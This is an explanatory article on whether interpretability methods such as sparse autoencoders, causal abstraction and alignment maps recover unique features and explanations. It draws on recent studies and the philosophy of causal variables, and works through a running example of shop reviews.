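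When the conditions hold, the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and strengths, up to order and sign, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) report in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that older guarantees for learned dictionaries typically assume instead that the strengths are independent and the directions overlap little. Independence is hard to believe for text, since customers who write about late parcels, for example, are probably also more likely to complain about rude couriers.

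### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(Wv + c)

v̂ = Dz + d

The columns of D are the dictionary, and researchers usually fix their lengths at 1. In the standard version, σ replaces negative values with zero. Training chooses W, D and the offsets c and d to minimise the average of

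‖v − v̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … ).

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises large strengths and pushes many of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

The encoder computes the strengths in one pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. This makes SAEs fast enough for language models but less accurate. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an encoder this simple cannot achieve the best possible recovery.

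Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified SAE that has no offsets or penalty and uses the same weights to read and write. For directions arranged like the three in the triangle, they prove that one optimal solution reads each feature along its own true direction. Each direction has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, so the features interfere. For the review with strengths (1, 1, 0), the SAE reads lateness as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and damage as 0.5, half their true strengths, and sets the negative reading for rudeness to zero. For strengths (0.4, 0.2, 0), it reads (0.3, 0, 0), missing the complaint about damage even though the activation contains enough information to recover it.

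Shrinking can also change which feature looks most important. In another example by Cui and colleagues, a feature with strength 1 shares an axis with an opposing feature of strength 0.8. The SAE assigns the stronger one a value of 0.2, below an unrelated feature of strength 0.5. These problems disappear under extreme sparsity, when almost every activation contains at most one feature. The solution then recovers the features exactly and is unique if the dictionary has the right size. Ordinary SAEs have separate encoder weights and offsets, which may compensate for some of the interference, so one shouldn't expect these exact errors in practice.

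*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested full SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE was given the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs recovered almost none, and one had only three directions with a cosine above 0.8 to a true feature. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction.

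In a more realistic setting, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common. This test is hard because K log(N/K) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions. But the TopK SAE succeeded in the simpler setting, so the failures in that setting were not due to missing information. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of recovery, and rare features, such as signs of an unusual kind of fraud in the reviews, are the most likely to be missing.

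### What changes with the seed

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether two training runs find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired features one-to-one across SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

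By this rule, two SAEs with about 131,000 directions each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Features without a match were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One of these, which a researcher using a different seed might never have found, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

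In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found much higher agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

| Study | Model and layer | Directions | Rule for a match | Average agreement between runs |
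|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder, one to one | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward | 32,768 | encoder and decoder, one to one | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder only, nearest direction | about 75% |

Dictionary size probably explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries when everything else stayed the same. The model also seems to matter, because overlap was much lower for Llama than for smaller models even when the dictionaries were equally large relative to the layer. The studies also use different rules for matching features, and requiring the encoders to agree excludes some pairs that a comparison of decoders alone would accept. Both studies checked whether requiring one-to-one matches affects the result,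 and it hardly does. The choice of layer alone would push the difference in the opposite direction, because Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in the residual stream of GPT-2 (the running total to which each layer adds its output) than in its feedforward layers. No experiment has separated all these influences, so the figures shouldn't be read as competing estimates of the same quantity.

Both studies set a low threshold for a match. In the shop example, the blend a has a cosine of 0.71 with s, so if one run found a and another found s, they would count as agreeing. Two unrelated directions almost never come this close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a match shows that the runs found something in common, but not that they separated the same variables.

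The studies agree on what affects stability. Allowing more active features lowers it, which fits the theory. Longer training raises it up to a point, but in the GPT-2 experiments about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens. SAEs with the older penalty on feature strengths are more stable than TopK SAEs. With about 60 active features, 81% of their features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

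The unstable features on GPT-2 mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable features and 11% of the time for stable ones. Explanations of stable features more often concerned phrases or groups of related meanings.

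### What changes with the size of the dictionary

The features an SAE finds also depend on how many directions the researcher has it learn. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and argued that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis. Paulo and Belrose describe two findings behind this view. First, a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several more specific ones. A small dictionary for the shop might have one feature for delivery problems, whereas a larger one might have separate features for late parcels, wrong addresses and wet boxes. Second, an SAE trained on the directions of the first SAE can break the first SAE's features into parts.

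Choosing the dictionary size is a different problem from seed dependence. Better training might lead every run to the same dictionary of a given size, but it wouldn't show which size is right. The theorems don't address this question, since they assume that a true number of features exists. In the synthetic experiments, the researchers know that number because they chose it.

### Controls with random weights

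Most SAE researchers judge features by whether they make sense. In the usual automatic test, one language model writes a short description of a feature from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can yield plausible automatic explanations even for transformers with random, untrained weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same with a random copy of GPT-2. Such a network has learned nothing, so its activations can only reflect structure already in the text and the architecture. For example, the same word produces similar activations whenever it occurs, and a direction that responds to it is easy to describe. Stability did distinguish the trained GPT-2, which kept a large set of stable features over a wide range of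 matching thresholds, from the random copy, where the stable share collapsed.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricted what the SAEs could learn. One control froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights at theirs. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

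The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the normal ones. With the same design and sparsity, they scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal SAEs. They also did about as well at isolating named concepts and at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. In a comparison using another design, they explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the normal SAEs.

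Fully frozen SAEs did worse on several tests. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. An SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for a normally trained SAE, but it matched the normal SAE on isolating concepts at one sparsity level, with an accuracy of 0.70. That test uses the best direction for each concept from more than 70,000, and some directions will fit by chance.

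Directions in the soft-frozen control can still learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that value. Even so, the result shows that the usual scores barely distinguish directions free to align with a feature from directions that must stay close to a random start. A high interpretability score means that a description predicts when a feature is active, but the network may not use the feature, and another dictionary might score just as well. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against SAEs.

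Their experiments also suggest why the learned features depend on the random seed. They noticed that decoder directions stay near their starting values while the loss falls early and then levels off. If small adjustments to random directions are enough for a good reconstruction, little would push runs with different starting directions toward the same features.

### Making the solution more stable

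Some researchers conclude that consistency should be an explicit goal. According to Nelson and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionary stability matters and that TopK SAEs are stable when measured by the cosine similarity of their directions.

Nelson and colleagues reply that a stable dictionary is not enough. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. In the triangle example, if strengths can be negative, one encoder could describe a review as lateness plus damage and another could describe the same review as negative rudeness, even though both use the same three directions. An interpreter would then get two different answers about what that review is about.

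They therefore changed the SAE in three ways. Their version allows negative strengths, so one direction can represent both a feature and its opposite. It adds a penalty that pushes the directions of features that might be active together towards right angles. One variant also replaces the encoder's single pass with five rounds of correction. They measured how similar the directions were between runs and how much the active features overlapped, calculated as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

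| Version | Direction similarity, synthetic | Active-feature overlap, synthetic | Direction similarity, Pythia-160M | Active-feature overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also the right-angle penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

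On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the full version was almost perfectly stable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard SAE, because the synthetic strengths could be negative and a standard SAE cannot represent negative strengths directly. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative strengths helped considerably. The full version had the most accurate reconstructions there but was slightly less stable than the standard one. The five-step encoder also reduced stability on a vision model.

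Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation, since a more expressive encoder should be able to find a solution at least as good. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, in which case there may be no single solution for the runs to find. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) provides some evidence for this. If features simply add up, the word "shovel" should keep its active features in the phrase "yellow shovel" and perhaps gain a few for the colour. Sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data, but on real text, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's features. Part of the reason may be that the language model represents a yellow shovel differently from a plain one, but then a simple sum of features is still the wrong description.

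Gerasimov and colleagues tried to select stable features instead of changing the training objective. They pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as a normal SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. The resulting dictionary is more dependable, but the method requires training several SAEs and leaves out features that only a few runs find.

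### Subspaces in place of directions

An unstable feature may belong to a stable subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, although the individual directions rarely matched. This resembles block identifiability.

They reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the plane itself was fairly consistent across runs. With so many features in two dimensions, many different sets of directions describe the data about equally well.

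In GPT-2, however, the unstable features spread over a space with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so the agreement is less striking than it was for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic model demonstrates one possible mechanism and does not prove that this mechanism causes every unstable feature.

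For some concepts, a subspace may be the right thing to recover. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single direction in the circle's plane is a better candidate for the feature than the others. An interpreter can describe the plane and the position of each day on it. But if a subspace contains several unrelated concepts, recovering only the subspace fails to separate them, which the SAE was supposed to do.

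### Stable features that are still wrong

If two runs produce conflicting descriptions of the same features, at least one description must be wrong, so recovery requires stability. But stability does not prove recovery, because runs can agree for other reasons, such as a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains earlier success in matching features across its layers.

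SAEs trained with different seeds can all make the same mistake if the training objective favours it. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with L and another, in a perpendicular direction, for the word "lion". Both have strength 1 whenever "lion" occurs, so an SAE that represents them separately incurs a penalty of 2 on their strengths. An SAE can instead learn a single direction halfway between the two and give it a strength of 1.41, which reconstructs the activation equally well with a lower penalty. The SAE's feature for L is then inactive on "lion", though it still activates on other words that start with L. Researchers call this absorption, and have observed it in trained SAEs.

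Every seed could find this solution, because it is sparser than the true one. A cross-seed comparison would then give the feature for L a perfect score, and its description would be correct for most words. Discovering the mistake would require information that the objective doesn't use, such as a list of words that start with L, or pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts, which sparse shift autoencoders use.

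## Whether a trained network has one correct causal explanation

A researcher who gives up on finding the causes of the reviews can still ask which variables the network itself computes with. This looks easier, since the researcher can read and overwrite every activation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note that brain scientists lack such access, and that someone who had it would still need to work out which computation the activations carry out. Experiments on small networks suggest that this question often has more than one answer.

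### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. An explanation consists of an algorithm with named variables and a map from activations to the values of those variables. It is correct if intervening on the activations that stand for a variable affects the network's output in the same way as intervening on that variable affects the algorithm's output.

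Suppose a customer and a courier each report whether a parcel was late and whether it was damaged. The shop wants a person to look at the case if they agree about exactly one of the two. Let x₁ and x₂ be the customer's and the courier's answers about lateness, and x₃ and x₄ their answers about damage, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A small network, adapted from an example by Geiger and colleagues, first computes

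h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Its later layers combine these into

y = max(0, |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)| − 0.99(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)),

and the network flags the case if y is above zero.

The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, L for agreement about lateness and D for agreement about damage, and flags the case if exactly one of them is true. Under the map, L is true when h₁ = h₂ and D is true when h₃ = h₄. An interchange intervention tests L by copying its value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base).

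1. In the base case, both say the parcel was late, but only the courier reports damage. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 1) give h = (0, 0, 0, 1) and y = 0.01, so the network flags the case.
2. In the source case, only the customer says it was late, and both report damage. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 1) give h = (1, 0, 0, 0) and again y = 0.01, so the network flags this case too.
3. The researcher reruns the base case but overwrites h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source. Now h = (1, 0, 0, 1) and y = 0, so the network doesn't flag the case.
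4. In the algorithm, L takes its source value, false, and D keeps its base value, also false. The algorithm doesn't flag the case either.

The network flags both original cases, so the result of the swap can't be a copy of either output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. This network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs for each variable, and the outputs match for all of them. For larger networks, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

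Even here, other variables are possible. We could replace D with a variable V for the final verdict, computed directly from all four answers, adapting another example from Geiger and colleagues. L and V together determine D, so we can translate between the two descriptions without losing information, and every intervention in one has a counterpart in the other. But changing L changes the output if we hold D fixed and not if we hold V fixed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of activations for each variable, as L and D have in this network.

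In larger networks, a variable may lie along a direction instead of in particular neurons. Researchers using distributed alignment search choose an algorithm in advance, then search for a place in the network where it fits. The method applies an invertible map to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse map before the network continues. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

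### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Many interpretability researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that performs the task on its own, and then work out what its parts compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the XOR network by itself and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations and with the interpretations of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in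 total.

Other researchers begin with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and they found 159 mappings in total, even after excluding any that a more inclusive mapping already covered.

Another XOR network, reported in more detail, helps to explain these numbers. It had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 interpretations. In one circuit, a neuron's activation is highest when neither input is true, lower when one is true, and lowest when both are. The neuron computes "neither" if the cut-off between true and false is 0.321, and "not both" if it is −0.003. A neighbouring neuron allows the same choice, and the later neurons can be interpreted to fit either one, which is part of why this circuit has 24 interpretations. Part of the ambiguity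 comes from allowing only two-valued variables. A three-valued variable for the number of true inputs would describe the neuron without a cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and swapping activations left only four with a perfect mapping in this network. Those four had 12 perfect mappings between them. The four formulas are more alike than they look, because they form two pairs whose members differ only in which intermediate values count as true. For example, "at least one, and not both" is the same rule as "not (both or neither)". All 12 mappings place AND, or its negation, in the same neuron. They differ in the roles they assign to two neurons that both track OR, and in whether a later layer adds a redundant step.

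The raw counts therefore exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. 85 circuits can also each be sufficient for the task, because the network has redundant parts. They conflict when someone claims that one of them is *the* circuit, which papers in the field routinely do, as Méloux and colleagues show. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

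### Larger networks

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The search skipped the densest circuits, so the true number of interpretations is higher.

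Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then showed no clear change, possibly because a network with more to learn has less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has much more to learn, and no experiment has established which effect is stronger.

Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted the network, but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

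Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers, so the whole network has either no perfect circuits or at least 3,209. But those last layers had only three neurons each, so the experiment mostly examines another tiny network with a bigger front end attached. Their stronger argument is that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should be able to explain why.

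### Maps that fit any algorithm

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but a proof can cover networks of any size. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function and a few other conditions hold, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table.

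1. Choose the map so that each coordinate has a different value for every input. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the input.
2. Swap one coordinate between two inputs. The new combination of coordinates never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map's behaviour on it is still open.
3. The combination reveals both the base and the source, which is enough to calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap. Let the inverse map send the combination to an activation from which the network produces that output.

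The map now does the algorithm's work, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, which Sutter and colleagues prove is almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights. For each layer, every output must be reachable from some activation. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer. The network must also perform the task correctly.

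A map may exist even if training doesn't find it, so the researchers also tried to learn such maps. One task resembled the parcel example. The network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and IIA exceeded 80% even for networks with random weights.

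An algorithm that stores the whole first list stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, no better than guessing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, because the maps were probably too small to memorise the full set. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on them.

They then tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each text, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller ones, though less accurately. The maps achieved perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem,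 which applies only to networks that can do the task.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The most common way to avoid this problem is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store each variable in a linear subspace. Some evidence supports this restriction. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex non-linear maps scored almost perfectly from the start.

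Sutter and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. The rule "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)", but the two versions have different intermediate values. They trained networks to store the intermediate values of one version. Linear maps then gave that version a perfect IIA in the relevant layer and the other about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on which version they had trained. Non-linear maps gave both versions nearly perfect scores. However, the training put the values into fixed groups of neurons, where a linear map could easily find them. If a network had developed its own non-linear code, a linear map might miss a variable that the network uses.

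Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how this happens, and their argument is easy to adapt to the shop. Suppose one neuron, r, controls refunds, which the network grants when r is above zero. Another neuron, g, is 1 for British spelling and −1 for American spelling, and nothing later in the network reads it. Take the coordinates

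p = g

q = r − 2g

An American base review with r = −1 has p = −1 and q = 1. A British source review with r = −1 has p = 1. Neither customer gets a refund. Copying p from the source to the base gives r = q + 2p = 1 + 2 = 3, so the network grants a refund. The experiment suggests that spelling controls refunds, but that connection exists only in the map.

The researchers found the same effect in real language models, using rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This case is harmless because English has no such rule and nobody would propose one. The case of Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying because a researcher could reasonably suppose that the model, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations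 alone failed to locate this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it.

When the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random pairs. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that addition doesn't depend on the supposed variable, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The geometry supported the same conclusion, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, the two directions could align. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that rotations alone can produce parasite features under stricter conditions, so banning the extra linear step would not rule them out.

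### Penalising complexity

Another approach is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, which assumes that networks encode information in ways that are simple by the researcher's own measure. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. For alignment maps, Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers debated the same question about probes years ago and did not settle it.

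Comparing how complex a map is needed at different stages of training can still be informative. Before the largest Pythia model had learned its task, only the deeper non-linear maps gave a near-perfect fit. Later in training, maps with one or two layers were enough. By then the model evidently stored the relevant information in a more accessible form, though this doesn't prove that it uses the proposed algorithm.

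### Testing on unseen inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this by training the alignment maps on one set of names and evaluating them on another. They could no longer align the algorithm with the randomly initialised model. For the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. This is the best evidence in their study that alignment can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't. The test assumes that the network processes new inputs by the same mechanism as familiar ones.

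Generalisation to new inputs does not rule out parasite features. The maps found by Sutter, Yao and colleagues also worked on held-out examples, because a direction that separates familiar inputs can separate new ones, whether or not the network uses it for the task. Generalisation also does not help choose between explanations of the XOR networks, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, and every perfect mapping already works on all of them.

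### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement for a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations that work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also assumes that a network and a simpler causal model can have more than one valid alignment. It compares circuits using compressed versions of their computations.

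This reply assumes very little about how networks encode information, and it still allows definite findings. In the XOR network with 12 perfect mappings, an interpreter can report that one neuron tracks AND, because this is true in every mapping, and leave the roles of the two OR neurons open. In a large language model, however, nobody can list all the explanations that fit. Researchers can compare only the ones they have found, much as they compare sparse autoencoder features across seeds, and an explanation that nobody has tried might conflict with those.

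## Whether the world has one true set of causal variables

The theorems about recovery assume that the reviews have one true set of causes, and concern whether evidence can single it out. Some philosophers of causation question this assumption, arguing that someone who knew the result of every possible experiment on a system could still describe it with more than one set of causal variables. If so, more evidence would not help, because there would be no unique set to find.

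### Two descriptions of the same customers

Suppose again that topic influences mood:

t := ε₁

s := 0.5t + ε₂

Now define r = s − 0.5t, which measures how unhappy a customer is compared with what is usual for the topic. Anyone who knows t and r can work out s, so the pair (t, r) contains the same information as (t, s). In the new variables, the system is

t := ε₁

r := ε₂

The first description has an arrow from topic to mood, and the second has no arrow. Both fit the reviews equally well. They also give the same predictions for anything the shop might do, although an action that looks simple in one may look complicated in the other.

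| What the shop does | Described with t and s | Described with t and r |
|---|---|---|
| Asks everyone to write about the product | t = 2, s = 1 + ε₂ | t = 2, r = ε₂ |
| Sends a voucher that puts everyone in the same mild good mood | s = −1 | r = −1 − 0.5t |
| Phones each customer and restores the mood usual for the topic | s = 0.5t | r = 0 |

The voucher sets s to a constant, but it makes r depend on t. A customer with t = 2 ends up with r = −2, and one with t = −2 ends up with r = 0. Someone who thinks in terms of r would see the voucher as an odd policy that treats customers differently according to what they write about, and someone who thinks in terms of s would see the phone calls the same way.

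This weakens the argument that interventions reveal the true causes. The method of Ahuja and colleagues recovers whichever coordinate an intervention holds constant, which is s if the shop sends vouchers and r if it makes phone calls. The proof is sound in both cases, but the variable it recovers depends on which intervention the shop used.

Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, makes the point with two particles on a line that stay where they are and do not affect each other. Over many such pairs, the positions P₁ and P₂ are independent, each with variance 1. Spirtes then describes each pair by

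C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Changing C from 7 to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4. So changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other.

C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. (C and D only redescribe the positions at the same moment, so the positions do not cause them.) Most methods of causal inference assume that correlated variables are causally connected, so they can go wrong when a researcher starts from C and D.

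*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, the family that includes the assignments for s and t, but leaves open whether it also holds when fresh noise enters at every time step. The title refers to a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. People who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Similarly, r looks artificial because we defined it from s and t, but we could equally have started with r and defined s as r + 0.5t.

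### Totals that hide their parts

Replacing s with r loses no information. Researchers often use variables that do lose some, and then the effect of an intervention may not even be well defined. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with cholesterol. One kind, LDL, causes heart disease, and another, HDL, prevents it. Suppose researchers do not know this and measure only the total. Spirtes and Scheines use these invented figures:

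| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A doctor who brings a patient's total to medium might put the patient in either of the two middle rows. With the frequencies in the example, the average risk in the population is about 48%, so the same instruction could greatly help or greatly harm the patient. A randomised trial would measure only the effect of the diet or drug it used, so its data would not show that another way of reaching the same total has the opposite effect.

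A blend can still be a good causal variable for one effect, even if it is ambiguous for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol: 10% if it is low, 30% if medium and 80% if high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, however it is set, but still no definite effect on another disease that HDL alone causes. Similarly, in the refund network, raising u = s + t to 2 always leads to a refund request, whether the customer becomes angrier or writes more about the product, but it does not determine how angry the customer is.

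Sometimes the ambiguity has no natural resolution. Spirtes considers two yes-or-no variables with no causal link between them, and a third that records only whether they differ. The first two could be a customer's and a courier's answers to unrelated questions. If the answers differ, changing either one makes them match, but the two changes may have different consequences. Both answers play the same role in the third variable's definition, so there is no reason to treat either change as the proper way to set it.

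Using totals as variables can also cause errors in algorithms that infer causes from observations. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, suppose that HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and a researcher measures only the two diseases and total cholesterol. The diseases are independent in the whole population but not among people with the same total. If someone with a medium total doesn't have the first disease, their HDL is probably low, so their LDL is probably high and the second disease is more likely. Standard algorithms infer from this pattern that both diseases cause cholesterol, which reverses the true direction.

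The data can sometimes reveal this mistake. If the diseases caused cholesterol, total cholesterol would normally also have its own source of variation. But all its variation comes from HDL and LDL, each of which also affects one of the diseases. Independent component analysis can detect that the total has no separate source of variation if the data are non-Gaussian and include measurements of something that HDL affects and something that LDL affects. This test can detect a total that leaves out information about its parts, but it can't choose between (t, s) and (t, r), because neither pair leaves out any information.

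### Choosing variables by what one can change

Two descriptions may contain the same information but not be equally good for studying causes. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses a requirement proposed by James Woodward and others that a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that effect. Dong divides this into two conditions. First, the effect must be determinate under ideal interventions, which change the supposed cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. Second, the intervention actually available must let researchers identify that effect without much ambiguity. Total cholesterol fails the first condition for heart disease in the original example, though not in the second version.

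Other criteria in this debate favour variables that can be set independently of each other, have stable effects in many circumstances, and leave few causal relations to describe. These criteria exclude many bad choices, but the first two do not favour s over r. The shop can combine any topic with any value of s or any value of r. The two descriptions are also equally stable. If a strike made topic matter more, so that s := 0.8t + ε₂, then r would become 0.3t + ε₂, and one assignment would change in each description.

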